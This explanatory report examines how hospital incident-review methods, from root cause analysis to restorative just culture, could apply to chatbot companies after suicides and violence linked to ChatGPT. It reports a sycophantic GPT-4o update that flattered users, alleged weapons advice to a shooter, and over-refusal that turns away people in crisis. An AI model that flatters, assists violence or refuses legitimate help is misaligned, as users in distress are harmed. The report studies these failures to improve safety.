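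Very few studies have examined the results of root cause analysis (RCA). Wu and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that RCA is meant to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it, but not whether the risk has fallen. This omission matters because each review takes 20 to 90 hours of staff time. Fifteen years later, Lea and colleagues still found no evidence in the studies they reviewed that investigations made care safer. François and colleagues cite a study of 139 American veterans' hospitals that found an association between the use of RCA and some measures of complications after surgery. However, the study's design could not show that RCA was the reason, and well-run hospitals may be better at both RCA and surgical care.

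There is good evidence that hospitals often do RCA badly, but it hasn't been proven that RCA cannot work. Few people have measured whether it reduces harm, so the lack of evidence for a benefit doesn't show that there is none. Still, the argument about single cases seems right, and it applies to any method that starts from one event. The practical answer is to treat each cause as a hypothesis and test it before relying on it. A chatbot company can test causes in the model's behaviour, but not causes in a user's life.

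### Why suicide is the hard case

RCA suits events with a short chain of steps inside one organisation, such as surgery on the wrong knee. A suicide usually follows from many factors that interact over months or years, most of them outside the investigating organisation.

Haylor and colleagues reviewed 16 papers on how community mental health services investigate suicides. RCA was the dominant method in more than 80 per cent, even though one paper reports that reviewers of mental health incidents rarely find a root cause. Several papers criticise reviews for concentrating on the patient's last contact with a clinician and neglecting everything before it. A minority described RCA as a source of useful insights. Haylor and colleagues conclude that no country has a real evidence base for how to investigate a suicide.

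Suicide is also very hard to predict. In 2017, Joseph Franklin and colleagues combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance. Reviewers who ask whether a suicide could have been predicted will therefore conclude in most cases that it could not, and may look no further. In Hong Kong, only three of the 214 reports made no recommendations, and all three concerned the suicide of an inpatient.

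Reviewers can more usefully ask whether the person received a good response to what they had disclosed, a question they can answer without establishing why the person died. The American rule that hospitals should treat every suicide within the time window as avoidable helps in the same way, as long as reviewers use it as a reason to investigate, not as a finding.

Only 27 per cent of people who died by suicide in England between 2010 and 2020 had been in contact with mental health services in the year before their death, according to figures that Haylor and colleagues cite. For some of the others, a chatbot company may be the only organisation with a recent record of their distress. That record can cover months, so reviewers should read more than the last conversation.

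Reviews of suicides can also do harm. Haylor and colleagues report a concern that RCA findings make services more risk-averse and restrictive. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to end every conversation that mentions suicide. This would prevent some dangerous replies but also turn away people who had told nobody else. A review of one death is likely to miss this harm because it does not include the people who benefit from such conversations.

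### What England did instead

England no longer requires an RCA for every serious incident. The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) has replaced the old Serious Incident Framework. NHS England, which runs the health service, published an early version in March 2020 and the full framework in August 2022. PSIRF became mandatory for NHS trusts in autumn 2023, according to *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On* (Couto and Welch, 2026).

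Under PSIRF, a trust studies its own safety data and writes a plan for which kinds of incident it will investigate in depth. National rules still require a full investigation of some events, including deaths more likely than not due to problems in care. For other incidents, the trust can choose a quicker review, or skip the investigation and work on a danger it already understands. For example, a trust with 44 similar pressure ulcers could work on preventing more.

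In place of RCA, PSIRF recommends a framework, SEIPS (the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety), rather than any single method. Investigators using SEIPS look at how six parts of a system affect one another: the people, their tasks, their tools and technology, their physical surroundings, the organisation, and the outside environment. They also compare how managers imagine the work with how staff actually do it. At a chatbot company, they might read the policy and also spend a day watching a reviewer handle flagged conversations. A user's circumstances and management decisions also fit clearly into SEIPS, whereas the framework for AI agents largely leaves them out.

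The best direct comparison so far is small. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compares seven RCA reports with seven PSIRF reports from one large mental health trust in England. The RCA reports were chosen at random from the 28 investigations the trust completed in the year to January 2023, before it adopted PSIRF. The PSIRF reports cover all seven investigations it completed under the new framework in the year to January 2025.

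Each report received a score from 0 to 2 on several criteria. The average score rose from 0.86 to 2 for involving the people affected, including families, and from 1.14 to 2 for using a systems approach. Scores for avoiding blame and hindsight also improved, but there were so few reports that this difference could be due to chance. The scoring tool was designed for the new kind of investigation, so the higher scores partly reflect that investigators were following the new instructions.

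The newer reports made more recommendations, but not stronger ones. The seven older reports contained 57, about eight each, and the seven newer ones contained about 135, or about 19 each. Administrative measures, such as training and revised policies, made up 82 per cent of the older recommendations and 89 per cent of the newer ones. This difference could also be due to chance. The events differed too, since all seven newer reports concerned non-accidental deaths or homicides, while the older ones included a medication error and a case of aggression.

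Even so, if RCA were the main cause of weak recommendations, replacing it should have produced noticeably stronger ones. PSIRF does not remove the more likely causes, such as limited money and authority, and the difficulty of designing a physical safeguard against a danger that arises from someone's life. Old habits may also have contributed, since the trust had only recently made the change. Challinor and colleagues did not measure whether patients were safer.

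AI companies could usefully copy the way PSIRF involves families and lets trusts avoid repeating the same investigation. They should be more careful about copying the freedom it gives trusts to choose priorities. An English trust has to agree its plan with outside bodies, whereas an AI company could decide, without telling anyone, that suicides were not a priority. The company should publish its criteria in advance and review every known death that meets them. It can then decide how deeply to investigate each death and which near misses to study.

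## Choosing and testing corrective actions

Most recommendations in hospital reviews are for training and revised policies, whichever method the team used to find the causes. The action hierarchy is meant to push teams towards better recommendations. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans, drew it up in 2001 by adapting a ranking that other industries had used for decades to protect workers.

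### Why some fixes last longer

The full ranking of corrective actions is in *RCA2*, a guide that the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) now hosts and the Joint Commission refers hospitals to. Weaker actions include training, new policies, warning labels and having a second person check a calculation, all of which depend on people remembering to do the right thing. Intermediate actions give people some help, such as a checklist, extra staff at busy times or a computer alert when two drugs interact. Stronger actions change the equipment, the building or the process so that the safe way is the easiest or only way. For example, a hospital can buy tubing that physically connects only to the correct device.

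Stronger corrective actions last longer because they still work when staff change. Retraining a nurse who made a mistake does nothing to stop the next nurse from making it in the same conditions. Training everyone helps for a while, but people leave and forget, whereas a change to the tubing works the same way on every shift.

IHI accepts that weaker actions are often necessary, but considers them unlikely to be enough on their own. The Joint Commission's *Guidelines for Development of Strong Corrective Actions* recommend at least one intermediate or stronger action for each root cause, with weaker ones as a temporary measure, although a plan needs only one such intermediate or stronger action overall to be accepted.

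IHI also tells review teams to recommend the most effective action they can think of and leave top management to decide whether it is worth doing. If management rejects an action, it should record the reason and share it with the team. Such a record would be valuable at an AI company, where the most effective action might be to delay a launch, because it would show who accepted the risk of going ahead.

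### A hierarchy for AI products

The VA's ranking can be translated for a chatbot company roughly as follows.

| Strength | Hospital example | Chatbot equivalent | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | New policy, training | Revised policy text, training for the people who read flagged chats | Works only if each person remembers it and has time to apply it |
| Intermediate | Drug alert, surgical checklist | Lower classifier threshold, checklist before a release | Prompts people at the right moment, but they can miss or override the prompt |
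| Stronger | Tubing that fits only one device | Automatic limit on a risky feature, blocked release, withdrawal of a model | Takes effect even if nobody remembers the incident |

A lower classifier threshold will flag more messages, but the extra flags may go unread if the team reviewing them is already behind. An automatic limit doesn't need a reviewer. For example, OpenAI's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so when a classifier has detected a risk of suicide, the company could have its software stop passing earlier messages to the model after the conversation reaches a certain length. OpenAI would need to test this first, because the model might lose track of what the user had disclosed.

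A release checklist is an intermediate action because a manager in a hurry can tick the boxes without doing the checks. It becomes a stronger action if the release software blocks the launch of any model that has failed a self-harm test. Someone will still be able to override the block, so the company should require a named executive to sign for any exception.

Instructions to the model are harder to classify. A new line in the system prompt reaches every user at once, like a software change, but the model may not follow it reliably, so it seems closer to a policy than to a physical change in equipment such as tubing.

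Retraining the model is the most uncertain case. It resembles a stronger action because it changes the product itself and doesn't rely on people remembering to do something. But retraining can also alter the model's behaviour in conversations that nobody thought to check, whereas an engineer can see what has changed when a new door is fitted. The overly flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, came from an update meant to improve the product. Retraining should therefore count as an intermediate action at most until the model has passed tests for the old fault and across a wide range of other conversations.

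The ranking also covers only how much a fix depends on people. A classifier isn't affected by fatigue, but it can make the same error every time. Lea and colleagues found little direct evidence for these hierarchies even in hospitals, so a high rank is a reason to try an action first, but the action still needs testing.

### A checklist built from reviewed suicides

The best hospital evidence that reviews can lead to fewer deaths comes from the VA's mental health wards. VA researchers examined many root cause analyses of suicides on these wards together and found that physical hazards on the wards were associated with the deaths. In 2006 the VA began using this finding to develop the Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist, which lists hazards and suggests how to remove them. The group that wrote it included nurses, engineers, architects and psychologists. Since November 2007, every VA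 hospital with a ward for actively suicidal patients has had to inspect the ward every three months and report what it found and fixed.

In *A Checklist to Identify Inpatient Suicide Hazards in Veterans Affairs Hospitals*, Mills and Watts report that 113 facilities identified 7,642 hazards in the first year and dealt with 5,834 of them (76 per cent). A checklist alone would be an intermediate action, but this one led to changes in the buildings, which are stronger actions. VA Research Currents, the department's research newsletter, calls this "hardwiring" the changes into the wards.

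*Sustained Effectiveness of the Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist* (Watts, Shiner and colleagues, 2016) counted suicides on the wards from 2000 to 2015. There were 24 before the checklist and five after. The rate fell from 4.2 to 0.74 per 100,000 admissions, a drop of 82 per cent, and there were no suicides in the last three years.

However, the study had no comparison group, and the rate was already falling. It went from 6.1 in 2002 to 2.4 in 2007, rose to 3.6 in 2008, and then stayed at or near zero. Any estimate of how many deaths the checklist prevented therefore depends on what would have happened without it. The wards had about 78,000 admissions a year, and five deaths occurred between 2008 and 2015. There would have been about 26 if the average rate for 2001 to 2007 had continued, about ten if the rate had kept falling by the same percentage each year, and about five if it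 had kept falling by the same amount each year.

These are rough calculations from very small numbers, and the straight line is an unlikely forecast because it reaches zero by about 2013. Still, they show that the checklist's effect was probably smaller than the 82 per cent drop suggests. But reviews may also have contributed to the earlier fall, since the VA had been carrying out root cause analyses since 1999.

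Watts and colleagues list other explanations. Hospitals may have failed to report some suicides, or the patients they admitted may have changed. Some deaths may also have been delayed until after discharge, in which case the wards became safer but the number of lives saved was smaller than the fall in deaths on the wards. British experience is less encouraging. The 2025 *Umbrella review of psychosocial and ward-based interventions to reduce self-harm* notes that suicide rates among UK inpatients have not changed since 2016, although prevention has focused mainly on the ward environment. British wards may already have removed most of the hazards by then.

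Despite these doubts, an AI company could copy several things the VA did. The VA looked for hazards common to many deaths, required every site to check for all of them, and counted how many each site removed. A chatbot company could keep a similar list and check every version of its product for those hazards, including the voice mode and the accounts for teenagers.

### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI introduced alerts for parents in September 2025, the month after the Raines sued. The alerts address the risk that a chatbot may receive clear signs of a teenager's distress while the parents know nothing. In July 2026 the company said it would also tell parents when a teenager's linked account broke its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). Alerts about eating disorders followed in August. These alerts are an intermediate action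 because the software detects the danger, but a parent must already have linked the accounts and must respond well.

An outside group has also tested them. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes more than 4,000 prompts that its staff ran before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an advocacy group, and is partly funded by companies whose products it evaluates. Testers posing as teenagers used more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent to talk about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, in some cases for an hour. No parent account received an alert. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that the wider testing produced four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

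OpenAI objected that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, *Not safe for kids*, 2026). Tom Siegel, who heads the institute, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts (NPR, *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026).

If a dozen fully linked accounts had all failed, the true chance of an alert in such a conversation would probably be below about 22 per cent. A test of only "several" accounts is much less precise. Either side could settle the matter by linking new accounts, waiting two days and running the same conversations again. But the delay is itself a weakness, because a parent may link the accounts the same evening they become worried.

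Retiring GPT-4o was a stronger action because nobody can receive a harmful reply from an unavailable model. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* reports that OpenAI withdrew the model after eight lawsuits alleged that its overly affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. This summary is AI-written and doesn't quote OpenAI's reasons, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason. Companies also retire old models to save money.

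Withdrawing GPT-4o does not show that its replacement is safer. OpenAI could test this by replaying the conversations from the lawsuits on the newer model and publishing the results. It should also have looked at how the withdrawal affected people who had become dependent on GPT-4o, some of whom may have found its sudden loss distressing.

In May 2026, OpenAI began introducing a feature for adults called Trusted Contact. It addresses cases where someone in crisis tells only a chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user nominates another adult, who must accept within a week. If the software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message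 without any details of the conversation.

This is another intermediate action, and its main weakness is probably enrolment. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that ChatGPT did not mention the feature to a new user. When she asked about it, the chatbot at first replied that she might be thinking of another app. The feature also did not work in voice mode. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no figures.

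An invented example shows why those figures matter. Suppose 5 per cent of users in crisis have a trusted contact, the software detects 80 per cent of crises, reviewers approve 90 per cent of those, and 70 per cent of contacts read the message in time. Multiplied together, these rates mean the feature would reach about 2.5 per cent of users in crisis. Detecting every crisis would raise this only to about 3 per cent, whereas increasing the share of users with a trusted contact to 20 per cent would raise it to about 10 per cent.

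OpenAI's new rules on contacting the police followed the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, which killed eight people. Software had flagged the suspect's conversations, and employees had reviewed them and blocked the account, but the company decided not to contact the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*. The suspect had a second account, so the block did not end their access to ChatGPT.

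In February 2026, OpenAI wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that it had changed its referral rules over the previous several months. Global News asked exactly when, after getting no answer to similar questions the day before. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports that the company also promised to report threats even if the user names no target or time. Solomon later said that OpenAI would apply the new standards to past cases, but *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company did not confirm this to BetaKit.

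A new referral threshold is mostly a weaker action, because it is a policy that reviewers must apply to ambiguous messages under time pressure. OpenAI made 200 or more referrals in the third quarter of 2026, which shows that staff are using the policy, but not how many of the threats were real, how many real threats staff missed, or what happened to people the company wrongly reported.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, which could provide an outside check, but the company is challenging the order (*OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, The Canadian Press, 2026). The rules may also address only part of the problem. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a media report alleging that ChatGPT gave the shooter advice about weapons and joined in violent fantasies.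 If the allegation is true, OpenAI also needs to change how the model replies, because calling the police sooner would not fix that.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether changes like these worked. Popchanovska and colleagues collected 9,705 entries on AI incidents from three public databases and classified the responses. They caution that their data cover what companies and others reportedly did or promised, but not whether those responses were carried out or reduced harm.

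### How many clean replays are enough

A company can replay the recorded conversation on the new version to measure whether a change has made harmful replies rarer. Even if it generates 300 replies and raters find none of them harmful, the fault may still be present.

If the true rate of harmful replies is *p*, the chance that all 300 test replies are clean is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. A model that still gives a harmful reply 1 per cent of the time would therefore pass the test about 5 per cent of the time. If the model passes, the company can rule out rates above about 1 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, but not lower rates. In a million similar chats, a rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 harmful replies.

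| Replays, all clean | Highest rate still plausible | Harmful replies in a million similar chats |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The true rate could be far below these limits, or even zero. But with over a million ChatGPT users a week discussing suicidal plans, 300 replays are too few. Generating 30,000 replies is cheap. People could not read them all, but a second model could sort them first. Raters would then need to check a random sample of the replies it passed to estimate how many harmful ones it missed. If it missed one in five, the limit for 300 clean replays would rise from 1 to about 1.25 per cent.

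The company also needs to know how often the old version gave harmful replies. If it did so 6 per cent of the time, 300 clean replays are excellent evidence of improvement, because the old version would almost never produce that result. If the rate was 0.5 per cent, the old version would pass the same test 22 per cent of the time.

### Fixing more than one transcript

Even 30,000 replays of one conversation without a failure show only that the model now handles that conversation. Engineers who work from a single transcript may remove its particular phrases without fixing the underlying fault. This is tempting after a lawsuit because reporters will test the new version with the transcript in the complaint.

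It is better to test a fix on many variations of the original conversation than on the original alone. The investigators could change the user's age, language and way of hinting at distress, make the conversation shorter or longer, and add real conversations with a similar pattern, subject to privacy rules. They should keep half of this set hidden from the engineers. If harmful replies fall from 6 per cent to zero on the original transcript but only from 6 to 5 per cent on the hidden half, the fix has barely worked beyond that one conversation, and the company should go back to looking for the cause.

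The parental alerts may illustrate this danger. The institute inferred from its four alerts that the system gives more weight to an account's history than to the seriousness of a message. A system designed around the best-known lawsuits, which describe months of conversation, might do the same and miss a teenager who discloses a crisis on the first day. Only OpenAI can confirm whether this is why the system behaves as it does.

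### What a fix can make worse

The easiest way to eliminate harmful replies about suicide is to make the model refuse to discuss it. The model would then pass every test that replays a past incident, but it would turn away people who had told nobody else about their suicidal thoughts. Bereaved relatives, students and nurses would also lose useful answers.

For this reason, raters should score each reply for helpfulness as well as harm. They could record whether it responded to what the person wrote, suggested suitable help and left room to continue the conversation. The company should also test the new version on harmless conversations that mention suicide and count how many it refuses. After release, it can track how many users stop writing immediately after a crisis message, though some of them will have left to call the number. It could also ask people who have been suicidal to judge the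 replies. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, told NPR that her group had held such focus groups about chatbots, and that participants liked the idea of choosing a contact in advance.

Alerts to parents also have side effects. Teenagers who know that a parent may receive one might hide their feelings or move to a chatbot without alerts, and for some of them the parent is part of the problem. A company could survey families who received an alert and count how many teenagers unlink their accounts afterwards.

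The tests of ChatGPT for Teens show how a change can improve one thing while another gets worse. After the launch, ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But Fowler reports that among prompts that clinicians thought called for a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33 to 23 per cent, and referrals to a specific health professional fell from 68 to 58 per cent. OpenAI told Fried that its own, larger data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18. Both findings could be correct, because more teenagers may have raised the subject even if each of them was less likely to see a hotline.

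The company should set its limits before testing to prevent arguments about the results afterwards. It might require harmful replies to fall by at least 90% on the hidden set, while wrongful refusals rise by no more than one percentage point. The *Event Investigation and Analysis Guide* from AHRQ, a US government health agency, advises hospitals to test or simulate an action before introducing it fully where they can. A chatbot company can simulate a change with replays, then test it by releasing it to a small share of users. It should watch that group closely and be ready to reverse the change. These tests don't count deaths among users, which is a separate and much harder problem.

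### Checking that the fix survives

The Joint Commission requires an owner and a date for each action. IHI adds that the owner should be one person with the authority and money to act, because a committee dilutes responsibility. It also suggests measuring both process and outcome. For a new hand gel, a hospital might watch 100 encounters between staff and patients over a week, expecting staff to use the gel in 95 of them, and then look for a 20 per cent fall in infections passed on by staff.

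ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from an American association of healthcare risk managers, recommends a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the final review meeting. It also recommends audits to confirm that staff have kept to the plan for 12 to 18 months, much longer than the 120 days for which hospitals usually report a measure of success to the Joint Commission.

A fix to a chatbot may not last as long as a physical fix, such as a new door in a hospital. The company may replace its model several times within 18 months, and any new version could bring the old fault back. It should therefore keep the test conversations from every case it has reviewed, run them before each release, and block the release if the new version fails.

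## What a blameless review needs

A company can keep every log and still not know why a safeguard failed. A log may show that a reviewer closed a flagged chat after 40 seconds, but only the reviewer can explain why, and they will probably keep quiet if the answer could get them fired. Blameless review is meant to remove that fear, but people use the term loosely for three practices that treat those involved quite differently.

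### Blameless, just and restorative

John Allspaw popularised the blameless post-mortem in 2012 while he was senior vice president for technical operations at Etsy, an online marketplace. Engineers there describe what they did, expected and assumed, without fear of punishment, according to *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made*. Allspaw argues that punishing one engineer teaches the others to hide details, so managers know less about how people really work and further errors become more likely.

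In its reliability handbook, quoted in *Blameless Post Mortems*, Google tells staff to assume that everyone involved "had good intentions" and acted correctly on the information they had. Google says in *Postmortem Culture* that this approach makes systems more reliable, but it bases the claim on its own experience.

*Just culture* is a policy of responding differently to honest error and recklessness. It comes from the psychologist James Reason and the safety engineer David Marx. *Just culture in healthcare settings* (McKay, Innes and Hope, 2025) describes its categories as human error, at-risk behaviour (such as a shortcut whose danger the person underestimates) and reckless behaviour. Managers typically console people after errors, coach them about at-risk behaviour and discipline them for recklessness. Reason also proposed a substitution test, under which blaming the individual makes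 little sense if a colleague with the same training would have done the same thing in the same situation.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher in Australia, thinks this is still a system of rules, violations and penalties. His alternative, *restorative just culture*, starts from different questions. Kaur, de Boer and colleagues list them in *Restorative Just Culture*: which people did the incident harm, what would help them, and who has a duty to provide that help? The people harmed can include staff. Those responsible explain what happened and take on duties to repair the harm and prevent it from happening again.

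An invented case shows how the approaches differ. A reviewer at a chatbot company closes a flagged conversation after 40 seconds because the team's quota allows one minute per chat. The user dies by suicide a week later. A manager had set the quota to clear a backlog that had built up after an executive cut the testing of a new model from six weeks to one.

| Person | Blameless post-mortem | Just culture | Restorative just culture |
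|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Explains why closing the chat seemed reasonable | Probably an error or a shortcut, so support or coaching | Receives support and helps redesign the work |
| Manager | Explains what they knew when they set the quota | Probably at-risk behaviour, so coaching | Hears from reviewers and has to set a safer quota |
| Executive | Explains the decision, if the review gets that far | Discipline, if they knowingly ignored a serious risk | Answers to the family and staff, and has to restore the testing |
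| Family | No set role | No set role | Tells the company what they need, such as an explanation or an apology |

The post-mortem would probably get the reviewer's story fastest, but it offers no way to deal with an executive who knew the danger. Just culture does, if someone is willing to call the executive reckless. Kaur and colleagues point out that it remains unresolved who should decide what counts as reckless, and that rank affects which penalties people regard as just. In this case, a human resources department that answers to the executive would probably decide.

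The substitution test also works badly for executives. It rightly protects the reviewer, since most colleagues with the same quota would have closed the chat. But executives at rival companies might also have cut the testing, so the test could excuse a reckless decision just because it is common in the industry.

Restorative just culture is the only one of these approaches that gives the family a set role. Its weakness is that it depends on powerful people accepting their obligations.

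### The Gold Coast reviews

The most relevant evidence comes from a public mental health service that covers about 600,000 people on Australia's Gold Coast. Kathryn Turner, Nicolas Stapelberg and colleagues introduced restorative just culture there alongside Zero Suicide, a programme in which a health system screens, treats and follows up all patients at risk of suicide and measures the results. Combining them makes sense because a target of zero can make every death look like somebody's failure. *The impact of adolescent suicide on professionals in secure residential youth care* reports that such a target seemed to contribute to a culture of blame among staff.

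From November 2018, reviewers on the Gold Coast included members of the team that had treated the patient, and the process called for an early conversation with the family about their questions and recommendations. The service mostly avoided root cause analysis because the teams that carried it out came entirely from outside the treating team. *Restorative just culture significantly improves stakeholder inclusion, second victim experiences* (Turner, Sveticic and colleagues, 2022) compared 39 reviews from the two years before the change with 19 from the year after. It also reports surveys of 297 staff in 2017 and 315 in 2019, roughly half the workforce each time.

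| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who trusted the hospital to handle incidents fairly | 25.3% | 40.3% |
| Staff who feared disciplinary action | 34.9% | 27.3% |
| Staff who felt blamed | 20.3% | 16.5% |
| Recommendations per review | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Recommendations that auditors rated weak | 73.2% | 61.3% |
| Recommendations with a plan to check that staff carried them out | 64.8% | 96.0% |
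| Recommendations with a plan to evaluate whether they worked | 7.0% | 22.7% |

The rise in trust is too large to be a sampling accident. Turner and colleagues call the fall in blame statistically significant, but with about 300 people in each survey, a simple comparison of the two percentages suggests chance could easily explain it.

Recommendations improved mainly in their follow-up plans. Auditors rated only 8 per cent of the later recommendations strong, about the same share as Lea and colleagues found in 11 older studies. The review teams rated twice as many of their own recommendations strong, so an AI company should not let its investigators grade their own work. Turner and colleagues argue, plausibly but without testing it, that actions low on the hierarchy, such as better coordination between teams, may suit complex care better than their rank implies.

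This is a weak design for showing that the new approach caused the improvements. The study had no comparison service, and the mix of incidents changed. Suicides accounted for 34 of the 39 earlier reviews but 8 of the 19 later ones, which also covered seven suicide attempts. The service had begun moving away from RCA before 2017, and it introduced a peer support programme for staff as part of the change. Dekker was one of the authors, most of whom worked for the service.

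The study also did not measure whether patients were safer. The smaller number of suicides among the later reviews is not evidence of fewer deaths, because the periods differ in length and the figures are counts of reviews, not deaths.

The service had a record of asking patients or relatives for their views, or considering their feedback, in only 11 of the 19 later cases. Everyone it asked agreed to contribute. Turner and colleagues did not survey families about the process, which is a serious omission for an approach that begins with the needs of the people harmed.

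### Mersey Care

Mersey Care, an NHS mental health and community trust in north-west England with about 8,000 staff, made a similar change over 18 months from 2015. It stopped suspending staff after incidents unless there was evidence of a threat, removed judgmental language from its policies and replaced investigations of supposed offenders with conversations between everyone affected.

Kaur and colleagues report that disciplinary and suspension cases in two operational units fell 44 per cent, from 66 before the new approach to 37 after it. Reports of adverse events rose 7 to 18 per cent a year from 2014 to 2017. Kaur and colleagues treat this increase as a sign of trust, but it started before the new approach did.

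Their headline estimate of a £2.5 million saving is weaker still. They found that salary, legal and termination costs had fallen by about £5 million and assumed that the new culture accounted for half of that. Corrected for inflation and acquisitions, the salary bill fell from £157 million to £143 million in 2016/17, then rose to £154 million the next year, so most of the apparent saving comes from one year. Robert de Boer, who worked on the study, calls the evidence of economic benefits anecdotal in a chapter he wrote with Kaptein.

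The researchers interviewed managers rather than frontline staff, and two of the trust's executives were co-authors. MiP's *Amanda Oates, Mersey Care NHS Foundation Trust* credits the new culture with an 80 per cent cut in disciplinary cases, nearly twice the fall in the study, though the two figures may cover different periods. NHS England (2021) describes the change as incomplete, with some parts of the trust embracing it more than others.

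*Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies published since 2021. Staff in supportive, non-punitive organisations generally reported less distress after an incident, but most of the studies surveyed people only once and had no control group. No study followed staff over time to see whether they reported more incidents or spoke up more. The main expected benefit of blameless review, that people who feel safe will reveal more, is therefore plausible but almost untested in this research.

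### What AI developers have published

AI developers already publish post-mortems of faulty products in roughly this style. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users and reinforced their negative emotions. Engineers had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal in training. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

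The company also examined its decision to overrule expert testers who had doubts about the update. It had no test for sycophancy, and its other tests looked good. It later described the launch as "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users opt in to an early trial, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the usage figures look good.

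In *2nd May 2025*, software developer Simon Willison likened OpenAI's account of the update to a good outage post-mortem. The account is more candid than most corporate statements because it covers a management decision as well as a technical fault. But OpenAI gave no owner or deadline for the changes, and it wrote only that "we" overruled the testers, which could mean anyone from a product manager to the chief executive. It acknowledged that such behaviour could raise mental health concerns but didn't describe any search for users the update had hurt.

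Anthropic's September 2025 post-mortem covered three infrastructure bugs that had made its Claude models worse since early August. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality output too often. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the faults first looked like normal variation. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous quality checks on live systems and better debugging tools.

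Anthropic's later post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), describes a method that investigators of a death could borrow. Engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and measured the effect of each. An instruction to keep replies short had lowered one test score by 3 per cent, so they withdrew it. Anthropic also reset all subscribers' usage limits, which was a reasonable way to make amends to people whose coding tool had worked badly.

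None of these documents reviews harm to one person. Anthropic had no reason to include such a review, since its documents concern the quality of answers and code. OpenAI had more reason, but the best-known close reading of a single user's harmful conversation came from Steven Adler after he had left the company, as Wilkins describes in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*.

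### A death is not a server outage

A bereaved parent could fairly reject the comparison with software outages. Customers lose some time in an outage and the engineers gain nothing from it, whereas a death is permanent and the company may have profited from the decision that made it more likely. Assuming that everyone had good intentions does little damage after an outage. But after a death, investigators may need to find out whether an executive acted in good faith, and they can't do that if they assume the answer at the start.

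Blamelessness also protects people unequally. It began as a way to protect engineers and nurses from being scapegoated by their managers, but in the invented case the executive has the most to gain from it. "The executive cut testing to one week" becomes "the testing period was short", which hides the executive's decision. The executive keeps the bonus and learns that the next launch can be rushed too. Hospitals can tolerate some of this because licensing boards still deal with doctors' misconduct, but no board licenses the executives of chatbot companies.

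Defenders of just culture reply that it never excused everything. In HCPC's *How Mersey Care focused their workplace culture on justice and learning*, Mersey Care says that a culture where "anything goes" would be as inexcusable as one of blame. Organizations also tend to punish the wrong person, and they may have to protect junior staff to learn what senior staff decided. If the company dismisses the reviewer, the other reviewers will stop mentioning the quota, and nobody will trace it back to the shortened testing.

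A stronger reply is to run separate tracks for learning and accountability. Investigators on the learning track establish what happened and recommend changes, but have no power to discipline anyone. A board committee, regulator or court separately decides whether anyone should face consequences, using evidence it gathers itself. The RCA² guidance for hospitals already makes this separation by referring criminal and deliberately unsafe acts to other channels. OpenAI faces an outside accountability track whatever it does internally, since several states have subpoenaed it over user safety.

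Linking the tracks is the difficult part. If investigators learn that someone hid a failed safety test, they cannot ignore it. The company should therefore write down in advance what triggers a referral, such as knowingly breaking a safety rule, concealing evidence or retaliating against someone who objected. Investigators would tell the board committee that a case meets a trigger but would not hand over what staff had told them. This protection is imperfect because people in a small team will guess who talked.

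With those triggers in place, the objection no longer rules out blameless review for the reviewer, who had a minute to decide and a quota to meet. It still applies to the executive, who had weeks to decide, written warnings and the authority to wait. The more power and time to think a person had, the less protection they should get.

Separate tracks alone do not give a family anything. Patient Safety Learning's *Achieving a restorative just culture through the patient safety incident response framework* (2023) warns that an inquiry can compound the harm unless someone works to restore the family's trust at the same time. *Humanizing harm* cites research in which an informal explanation and a promise to investigate did not reduce formal complaints. It recommends asking those affected what they need, then offering an apology together with repair and prevention.

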